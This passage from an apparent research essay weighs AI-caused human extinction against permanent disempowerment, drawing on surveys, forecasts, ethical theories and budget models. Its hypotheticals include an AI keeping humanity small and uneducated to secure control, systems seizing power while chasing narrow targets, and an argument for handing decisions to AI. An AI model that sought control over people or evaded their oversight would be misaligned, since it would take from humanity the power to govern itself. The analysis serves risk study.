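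AI systems might protect people more steadily than the tsars protected bison, and they would have no reason to shoot people for meat. People could also do far more for themselves than bison can, such as storing food, warning each other, teaching their children what had happened and asking the systems for help. But those abilities could make people seem dangerous, because people, unlike bison, might build a rival AI. To secure its control, a system might keep the human population small, poorly educated and in one place, even if it also aimed to keep that population alive. That would make recovery less likely and leave people less able to survive if the system failed.

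## What researchers and forecasters estimate

Very few people have estimated the chances of extinction and permanent disempowerment separately, because most surveys ask about both at once. In February 2026, for instance, the organizers of a private summit on existential risk asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields let the organizers publish their answers, which ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent.

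Somebody who answered 25 percent might think that extinction accounts for nearly all of that figure or almost none. Only the written comments give any idea of how respondents divided their estimates. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a "significant chance" of permanent disempowerment, which they didn't think would necessarily make the future bad. Another thought full extinction would be "fairly hard" to bring about. A third thought that handing over control would probably go badly enough to make extinction likely too.

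Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind remained. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survived. Neither would necessarily count a world where benevolent machines made every decision, so the 25 percent figure may understate the chance that people permanently lose their influence.

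People who attend a summit on existential risk are also more worried about it than most. One reader of the results guessed that the invited group represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject and complained that attendees had received essays promoting particular views. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

Another commenter put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35 percent and generally agreed with Greenblatt, who puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25 percent. Together, these estimates imply about a 9 percent chance of extinction and a 26 percent chance of a takeover that leaves some people alive.

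### The 5 percent figure

The best-known survey figure, a median of 5 percent among AI researchers, also combines extinction with disempowerment. It comes from an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes four versions of the question. The first three concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

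| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| AI that outperforms people at every task has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

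The median for the second answer was twice the median for the first. It should have been no higher, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause such a catastrophe. AI Impacts assigned the first three versions at random, so the different wording probably caused the gap.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she chose the broad wording to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. She accepts that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments.

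Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. People worried about AI might have been more likely to respond, but that doesn't seem to explain the result, since respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. However, the questions may have made extinction seem more plausible. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part for this reason, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

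The format of the answers might matter even more. In an experiment that Grace describes, researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1-in-X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than the estimates people gave when asked in the usual way. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would be more likely to write 0 or 1 percent than 5.

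For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, without suggesting any answers. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fraud that is already happening. The sample may also be less representative, since the completed surveys came from about 4 percent of the people invited. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey.

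AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024, but had not published the results by October 2025.

### Newer panels that count deaths

The largest studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly cover disasters far smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. The 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. They thought 18 of these each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. With practical safeguards, they thought five would still exceed 10 percent.

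According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts defined a catastrophe very broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths would be about 0.01 percent of humanity, and a financial loss might kill nobody. The collapse of democracy is closer to disempowerment, but it would include people losing power to human dictators.

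The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare and distant events, set a much higher threshold in its survey of May and June 2026, which asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives AI experts' median answers for two scenarios. In 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

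| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A disaster could meet this threshold and leave more than 7 billion people alive, while a permanent loss of human influence would not meet it if people remained comfortable. The institute's summary gives no figure for extinction or disempowerment.

### Christiano's figures for takeover and death

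In 2023, Christiano tried to reduce this confusion by giving separate probabilities for several outcomes. He defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity has irreversibly "messed up our future" within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He divided the 22 percent into a 15 percent chance that systems built by people take over and a 7 percent chance that those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that eventually do. Of the 20 percent chance that most people die, 11 points come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46 percent chance of a ruined future therefore includes at least 26 points in which most people are still alive after ten years.

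Even Christiano's 20 percent is an estimate that more than half of people die, not that humanity goes extinct. He assumed, without being sure, that humanity would probably go extinct if most people died for reasons other than takeover. That assumption seems doubtful, since a war that killed 5 billion people would leave more than 3 billion.

Christiano warned that the figures had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50 percent one day and 66 percent the next. He said only the 15 percent was closely related to his work, and advised people not to defer even to that. Another researcher replied that many people would live reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers they imagined, and so put the chance of everyone dying at 15 to 20 percent. Estimates of extinction alone still differ widely. Critch puts the chance that everyone will be dead by 2050 at 85 percent, which is several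 times as high as most of the other estimates.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament separated extinction from mass death more clearly. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. One question asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or "reduce the global population below 5,000". The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report these medians for 2100:

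| Outcome caused by AI | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, but superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. They estimated that the probability of extinction from AI was about a sixth of the probability of catastrophe from AI. For nuclear weapons, the ratio was about one fifty-fourth (0.074 percent against 4 percent).

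Many forecasters argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that 2 million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 people worldwide belong to uncontacted tribes, which need nothing from the rest of civilization. Another team doubted that even a machine with the goal of making paper clips would search every island and jungle village for people to use as materials.

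Living in a remote place gives people less protection from a change to the whole planet, and two teams considered non-violent extinction scenarios involving such changes. In one scenario, an AI system reduces the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting. In the other, it cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. The tournament's published medians cover all AI routes together, so they don't show how likely forecasters thought these two scenarios were.

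Forecasts made in 2022 also depended on whether advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters estimated that if AI could fully substitute for human labour by 2070, the chance of extinction would be 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. The experts put it at 6 and 7 percent.

By 2025, forecasters had clearly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had known answers. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat, since they expected the technology to arrive more slowly, but it provides little evidence about whether the technology would kill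 everyone.

The results also don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on existential risk. For the distant questions, the organizers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk, but skill at guessing other people's opinions may not help predict an event that has never happened.

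### Asking when people will lose power

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI was very dangerous and 11 who were worried about it for eight weeks of reading and debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports their estimates of the chance of extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Such a collapse was defined as a population below 1 million, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics ended with a median of 0.12 percent and the worried group with 20 percent, not far from where they had started.

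The participants also estimated when AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The sceptics' median estimate was 2450. The worried group's was 2045, but its typical member also thought humanity had about an 80 percent chance of reaching 2100 without extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI.

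Of these studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that people worried about AI consider a loss of power much more likely than extinction. The evidence is still weak, because each group had only 11 members and displacement is not quite the same as disempowerment. One reader asked whether displacement would include people who followed the advice of AI systems that really did represent their interests. The same reader thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome in general.

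The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40 percent. These estimates again combine death with low wellbeing and leave out a future in which people are content but powerless.

None of these studies gives a probability for a particular non-violent route to extinction, such as waste heat or falling birth rates. The closest is a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Two of the scenarios involved losing power without a war: automation that leaves most people economically powerless, and misaligned AI systems that reduce the human role in decisions. Over 30 percent of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern, but Grace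 and colleagues ranked them ninth and tenth by extreme concern. Researchers might have rated them low because they seemed unlikely, or because they seemed likely but bearable.

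## How much the difference matters for priorities

Combining extinction and disempowerment in one survey question implies that they are roughly equally bad. If they aren't, a combined 25 percent chance could be dreadful or merely disappointing, depending on how it is split between the two. How bad each outcome would be is an ethical question, and people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree completely about how bad a comfortable life under machines would be.

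### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. At today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and the second would kill only 82 million more.

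His reason was how long the future could be. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If civilization lasted that long and its whole history were compressed into a day, everything so far would fit into the first half-second. A war that killed everyone would end that history, which the survivors of a war that killed 99 percent of people could eventually resume.

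Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors recover. He didn't discuss a fourth outcome, in which nobody dies but people permanently lose their influence. This outcome causes no more deaths than peace, but it could be much worse for the rest of human history than the war that kills 99% of people. If the 82 million survivors of that war still governed themselves, they might rebuild within a few thousand years and have nearly a billion years left.

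Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him about the wars. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, while people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness would regret the lost achievements in science, art and morality. The two groups might well disagree about the fourth outcome.

### Counting everyone who could live

Classical utilitarians add up the happiness of everyone who ever lives, so they need to know how many lives each outcome allows and how good those lives are. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that lives are equally good in every row.

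| Outcome | Assumptions | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Free humanity that stays on Earth | 8 billion people, 100-year lives, 10 million years | 800 trillion |
| Permanent disempowerment in comfort | The same | 800 trillion |
| Unrecovered collapse | 100 million people, 50-year lives, 1 million years | 2 trillion |
| Extinction | Nobody | 0 |
| Free humanity that settles space | The first row repeated around 100,000 stars | 80 quintillion |

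If people would never have left Earth, comfortable disempowerment loses nothing by this measure, and unrecovered collapse loses almost as much as extinction. If a free humanity would have settled 100,000 stars, a tiny fraction of our galaxy, then disempowered people confined to Earth keep only one part in 100,000 of the value, and all three failures look almost equally bad.

Soares reasons this way in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he says he thinks that whether people keep a tiny corner of the universe hardly matters compared with what happens to the rest of it. By the same arithmetic, the deaths of everyone alive today would hardly matter either, since 8 billion people are only one in 100,000 of the 800 trillion. Many people see this as a reason to distrust the arithmetic.

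### Counting only people who will exist anyway

Other philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Never being born harms nobody, so on this view extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. This reverses Parfit's ranking. The gap between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is now larger than the gap between that war and one that kills everyone, because the first gap represents 99 times as many deaths.

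On this view, how bad extinction is depends heavily on how it happens. Dying out through heat or hunger would be about the worst thing that could happen to people, but a fall in birth rates that ended with the last generation dying old and content would hardly be bad at all, except perhaps for the last few people, who might be lonely. By contrast, Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, considered a universal refusal to have children the greatest crime imaginable.

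The view also makes it hard to object to the permanence of disempowerment, because of what Parfit called the Non-Identity Problem. Large social changes affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations an AI-run world would contain entirely different people from a free one. A woman born under AI rule in 2200 couldn't complain that she would have been better off if humans had kept control, because she would never have existed. If her life is worth living, the loss of control has not harmed her. Parfit was sure that something was wrong with policies with bad effects of this kind, but admitted that he couldn't find the principle that explained it.

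Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows for people alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, a launch lengthens the average life when:

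(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom's simple model does not include disempowerment, but it is easy to add. Suppose AI systems take over and keep people healthy for 1,400 years, but a life without freedom is only half as good. Each person then gets the equivalent of 700 good years, compared with 1,400 if all goes well, 40 without superintelligence and none if everyone dies. By this standard, disempowerment would be a great improvement on the present, and extinction would be the outcome to worry about.

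The formula gives the same answer whether everyone has a 90 percent chance of dying together or 90 percent of people are certain to die, since both leave 140 expected years. Anyone who counts future generations would see an enormous difference, because 820 million people survive in the second case. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the far future. Bostrom presents this focus as one perspective among several and leaves future generations for later work.

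It also leaves out some of what people alive today want. Most of them hope that their grandchildren will live well, and many are working on something, such as a cathedral or a cure for a disease, that makes sense only if others come after them. Extinction would defeat those hopes even if it came after their deaths, and disempowerment might defeat some of them too.

### Achievement and self-rule

Parfit's second group values the sciences, the arts and moral progress, including progress towards a wholly just worldwide community. Parfit thought the highest achievements were still to come, especially in non-religious ethics, which he believed many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. Extinction would end all of this work. A collapse without recovery would end most of it, though some art, such as songwriting, could continue in farming communities.

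Disempowered people would have plenty of time to write novels and prove theorems, but their work might add little to the world's achievements if AI systems had already written better novels and proved everything people can understand. Part of the achievement of a just community, by contrast, is that people create it themselves, so they would not have achieved justice if AI systems gave everyone fair laws.

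Others value self-rule for its own sake. Bales leaves open how bad his three forms of disempowerment would be, and mentions that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. Most people who live under dictators still raise families and want to go on living, so a life without political influence can be worth having. Some of them risk their lives to overthrow the dictator, so they don't think such a life is nearly as good as a free one.

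During the Cold War, people argued about whether it would be better to be "red" or dead, meaning to live under Soviet rule or to die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objects that this greatly oversimplifies the issue, because no choice between policies is a stark choice between those two outcomes. A policy might make one of them less likely and the other more likely. Choices about AI are similar. A government that promised never to resist AI systems might save lives if they took over, but it would also make a takeover easier.

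People who preferred being red to being dead also kept some hope of being free later. Soviet domination of Eastern Europe ended in 1989, within the lifetimes of many who had watched it begin. Nobody could be certain at the start that a loss of power to AI systems would be permanent either, so any estimate of how bad it is should allow for some chance of recovery.

A few people doubt that human control is worth so much. An essay from Forethought argues that we should expect AI systems to make much better decisions than people on a range of important subjects, and that a world locked into something like current human values would probably miss almost all the value it could have had. It recommends handing decisions to systems that reflect on and revise their values. Because this argument is for giving power away deliberately, it gives little reason to worry less about systems that take power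 while pursuing targets such as lower reported crime or higher quarterly profit.

### Futures worse than extinction, and AI successors

Some disempowered futures could be worse than no future at all. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* distinguishes a world in which AI systems keep humans as "pets", with limited prospects but no immense suffering, from one they fill with severe suffering. People might live pleasantly on Earth while AI systems ran trillions of suffering digital minds elsewhere. A utilitarian would then prefer an empty universe, even if every human disagreed.

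The philosopher David Benatar argues that existence always harms the person who exists, and that it would therefore be better if humanity died out. He wants people to stop having children, but he opposes killing anyone. On his view, even a free and prosperous future is worse than none, and a disempowered future differs from a free one mainly in how much suffering it contains.

A future in which humans are disempowered might also be better than it looks if the AI systems had good lives. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people dismiss such futures because they picture a machine that makes paper clips. It quotes Christiano, who says many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, unless they choose to make paper clips.

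Valuable AI successors would make both disempowerment and extinction less bad, because they would carry on with or without us. If they gave the future 30 percent of the value of a good one, and surviving humans added 1 percent, avoiding the failure would gain at most 70 percent of a good future's value rather than all of it. Keeping humans alive after the failure would still gain only 1 percent. Someone who believes in such successors therefore has less reason to fear either outcome, but no extra reason to prefer disempowerment to extinction.

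Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) also suggests that if *Homo sapiens* alone died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilization eventually, since the planet will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. That makes human extinction somewhat less final if the rest of nature is left intact. This is less reassuring after an AI failure, because machines still running might already have taken the land and energy a new species would need.

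### The case for better futures

MacAskill thinks that people who care about the long run may pay too much attention to both outcomes. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he separates surviving, which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction and permanent disempowerment, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if we avoid them. The expected value of the future is then approximately:

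S × F

S is the chance that we survive this century, and F is the value of the future if we do, as a share of the value of the best future we could feasibly achieve.

MacAskill's own estimates are close to 80 percent for S, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and 10 percent for F, the value of the future if we avoid it, relative to the best possible future. Multiplying them makes the future worth 0.08. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise that to 0.10, while making the future as good as possible, without reducing the risk at all, would raise it to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large. Raising F from 10 percent to just 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the risks of extinction and disempowerment together.

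Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than it seems, because the worlds where one would otherwise happen are often badly run. Forethought's supplement gives an example in which we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and an F of 19 percent, or a badly run one, with a 38 percent risk and an F of 1 percent. The average F is 10 percent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance that we live in the badly run world, and the expected F falls to 1.9 percent.

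MacAskill also expects work on better futures to remain neglected, because hardly anybody would pay to ensure that distant galaxies are put to good use. By contrast, most people don't want to die, and at the American government's usual figure of about $10 million per life, Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all.

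MacAskill accepts that the argument is weakest on whether anyone can do much about F. A single company or country can build a bunker or pay for alignment research, but rules about settling space or the rights of AI systems require other people's agreement, often across borders. Some of these questions will also arise only after AI is much more advanced, when early work may be irrelevant and AI systems may be doing most of the thinking. A 36-fold difference in stakes is not enough to make the larger problem the higher priority if it is also a hundred times harder to make progress on, and nobody has good evidence on whether it is that much harder.

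The argument has an awkward consequence for comparing disempowerment with extinction, because the less we expect of a self-governing humanity, the less we should think it loses by giving up control. If a free humanity would achieve only 10 percent of what it could, then a disempowered world worth 6 percent of the best future would be more than half as good as the world we would otherwise have had. Forethought's model wouldn't count that disempowered world as a catastrophe, because it reserves the term for futures within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

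### When the number of deaths should change a plan

Greenblatt, whose essay for Redwood Research estimates the deaths from a takeover, thinks these estimates should rarely change what people do. On typical views, he writes, it probably shouldn't matter much whether a takeover has a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of causing extinction. Any survivors would still be disempowered, and the future would probably be much less good, so preventing a takeover is worthwhile in either case. Christiano agrees that the exact chance of billions of deaths makes little difference to how much he cares about AI risk. He says he cares a lot about whether humanity builds an excellent civilization, as well as about whether people die.

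Whether Greenblatt is right depends on how good disempowered survival would be. Call its value v, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the good future that people would otherwise have is worth 1. If e is the chance that a failure ends in extinction, preventing the failure gains:

1 − (1 − e) × v

| Value of disempowered survival (v) | Gain if extinction follows 10% of failures | Gain if extinction follows 90% of failures |
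|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

If v is 0.1 or less, Greenblatt is clearly right, because the gain changes by less than a tenth. At 0.9, the gain changes almost fivefold. Someone who wants humanity to settle the stars will probably choose a value near the top of the table, while someone who mainly wants people alive today to live long, healthy lives might choose one near the bottom and should care a great deal about Greenblatt's estimates.

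Even a fivefold change in the estimates might not alter a researcher's plan, because preventing takeover could still be the best available use of her time. The estimates matter more to people choosing between preventing a failure and making it less deadly.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose an AI failure has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, it has a 25 percent chance of ending in extinction and a 75 percent chance of leaving humanity alive but disempowered. A foundation can fund only one of two programmes. The first would reduce the chance of failure from 20 to 19 percent. The second would not change the chance of failure, but would reduce the chance that a failure ends in extinction from 25 to 20 percent.

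The first programme prevents failure in one of every 100 possible futures. Three-quarters of such failures would have left people alive in a world worth v, so the gain is 0.01 × (1 − 0.75v). The second programme changes one future in 100 from extinction to disempowered survival, so the gain is 0.01 × v.

| Value of disempowered survival (v) | Gain from preventing failures | Gain from preventing extinction after failure |
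|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.38% | −0.5% |
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.93% | 0.1% |
| 0.57 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.9 | 0.33% | 0.9% |

The gains are percentages of the value of a good future. The two programmes are equally good when v is about 0.57. The foundation should try to prevent failures if v is lower than that, and to keep people alive after a failure if v is higher. If v is negative, the second programme does harm, because it replaces an empty world with a worse one.

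The cut-off changes if one programme is cheaper. If the same money could eliminate the risk of extinction after a failure, the second programme would gain 0.05 × v and would be the better choice whenever v was above about 0.17. This might be possible if, for instance, nobody else had yet spent anything on keeping people alive.

The foundation would also have to consider what kind of worlds the second programme saved. Preventing extinction might mostly add worlds in which a few people live in a shelter on a ruined planet. If the average disempowered world were worth 0.6 but the rescued ones were worth only 0.1, preventing failures would gain 0.55 percent and preventing extinction only 0.1 percent, even though the average v of 0.6 is above the cut-off.

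Someone unsure about v might average over its possible values, and a small chance of a terrible world can then determine which programme looks better. With a 95 percent chance that v is 0.7 and a 5 percent chance that it is −10, the average is about 0.17, which makes the first programme easily the better choice. This method assumes that different moral views share a common scale, which is debatable. A utilitarian and someone who values only self-rule may have no agreed way to compare a trillion happy lives with one free election.

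MacAskill would suggest a third programme, which improves the future people get if nothing goes wrong. In this example, that future has an 80 percent chance, so making it 1.25 percent better would gain 1 percent. That is as much as the first programme could gain even if disempowered survival were worthless.

### Refuges, habitats and human influence

Refuges are the clearest example of a measure that protects only against extinction. A bunker with a few thousand residents could keep the species going but would give them no more influence over a machine economy than they had before. It might matter most after a breakdown that also stopped the machines, because the residents could then rebuild and govern themselves, and their world could eventually be worth almost as much as one where things had gone well. But such a breakdown would probably leave millions of farmers alive, so humanity would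 rarely need the bunker to survive.

Seed stores seem more useful in that case. A shortage of traditional seed could cause famine even if it didn't threaten the species, so a store would save many lives and might speed up recovery. Neither seeds nor bunkers would help much if industry kept heating the planet, unless somebody could also keep the bunkers cool.

Governments could protect the human habitat by agreeing on a limit to waste heat, or by reserving enough farmland and fresh water to feed everyone. If these protections held, people could survive even after losing all their influence. But a treaty protects people only while somebody enforces it. If AI systems later took control, the treaty would help only if they had some reason to respect it, so governments would have to build such limits into how AI systems operate while governments still could.

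Developers might also try to give AI systems at least a weak concern for living people, in case stronger forms of alignment fail. This would reduce the chance of extinction without making a takeover much less likely. But Greenblatt thinks a system might pick up specific preferences about humans because humans featured so heavily in its training, and that some of the resulting worlds could be somewhat worse than nothing. He considers this unlikely, and much less bad than a world designed to cause suffering. Still, a developer who thought it at all likely would want to know whether the system's concern for people was the right kind before strengthening it.

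Other measures protect human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping human expertise, decision rights that people can contest, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives to AI, well before any crisis. A country might keep training doctors after AI had become better at diagnosis, and give a court staffed by people the power to reverse automated decisions. Services would probably be slower and taxes higher as a result. If extinction were the only concern, much of that spending would be hard to justify.

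These safeguards would do little against AI systems that seized power suddenly. In a gradual loss of control, they would also protect people's lives, because voters who could still close a factory could stop it from poisoning their water. Keeping people alive does much less to keep them in charge. A guaranteed income could feed everyone for centuries and still leave them with no say. Anyone who values both survival and influence therefore has a reason to start with the measures against gradual failure that preserve influence.

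The chance that a failure ends in extinction can be a misleading measure of success. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if a programme mostly prevents catastrophes that people would have recovered from, a larger share of the remaining ones will be permanent. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that people recover from and a 5 percent chance of a permanent one. A programme that cuts the first to 5 percent and the second to 4 percent has made both less likely. But the share of catastrophes that are permanent has risen from 25 to 44 percent, so somebody who looked only at that share would conclude that the programme had increased the danger.

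### Telling people that everyone will die

In the discussion of Soares's essay in 2023, Carl Shulman, the researcher who estimated how much industry could move into space, wrote that most people care much more about whether AI will kill them and their families than about who controls the resources of the universe. He objected to Yudkowsky telling podcast audiences that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, which Shulman thought was false. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

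Shulman also worried about Soares's motive for predicting certain death. Soares cares most about the distant future, but that prediction is much better at persuading people who don't. Shulman therefore thought it important that Soares had good evidence for it and hadn't drifted into it because it was convenient. He compared it to climate activism, where campaigners shouldn't claim that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill 100 percent of humans.

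Soares rejected the charge. He said he had not thought about the question in depth, because he was mostly focused on making the future of the universe wonderful. But as far as he could tell, every plausible future for humanity passed through something he would count "pretty squarely" as death. He agreed that he shouldn't predict death if he meant that people would live on, confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome was unlikely. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families.

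Soares saw no need to mention stranger possibilities, such as aliens who restore the dead from stored records. He pointed out that most people believe in some kind of afterlife but still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding a caveat. Shulman said that his remaining objections were about the facts. He thought that even weak reasons, such as trade or scientific curiosity, could lead AI systems to leave people a small share of resources. In his view, that share wouldn't necessarily limit people to primitive technology or one solar system.

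The reply answers the accusation of insincerity but also concedes that Soares had given limited attention to the question his listeners probably cared about most. The answer would reverse some listeners' decisions about whether to want superintelligence. Suppose someone cares only about living longer and expects superintelligence to add 20 years to the 40 she has left. By Bostrom's formula, she should want it if her chance of dying in the attempt is below 33 percent. If a takeover has a 20 percent chance of happening and would kill half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt estimates, her chance of dying is about 10 percent and she should accept. If she believes that everyone will certainly die, she should refuse.

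A politician who learns that extinction is unlikely might make the opposite mistake and conclude that there is little to worry about. If we assume the same 20 percent chance of a takeover and Greenblatt's 25 percent chance that a takeover leads to extinction, there is a 5 percent chance that everyone dies and a 15 percent chance that some people live on without control of their future. Even the smaller risk is serious, since few people would board an airliner with a 5 percent chance of crashing.
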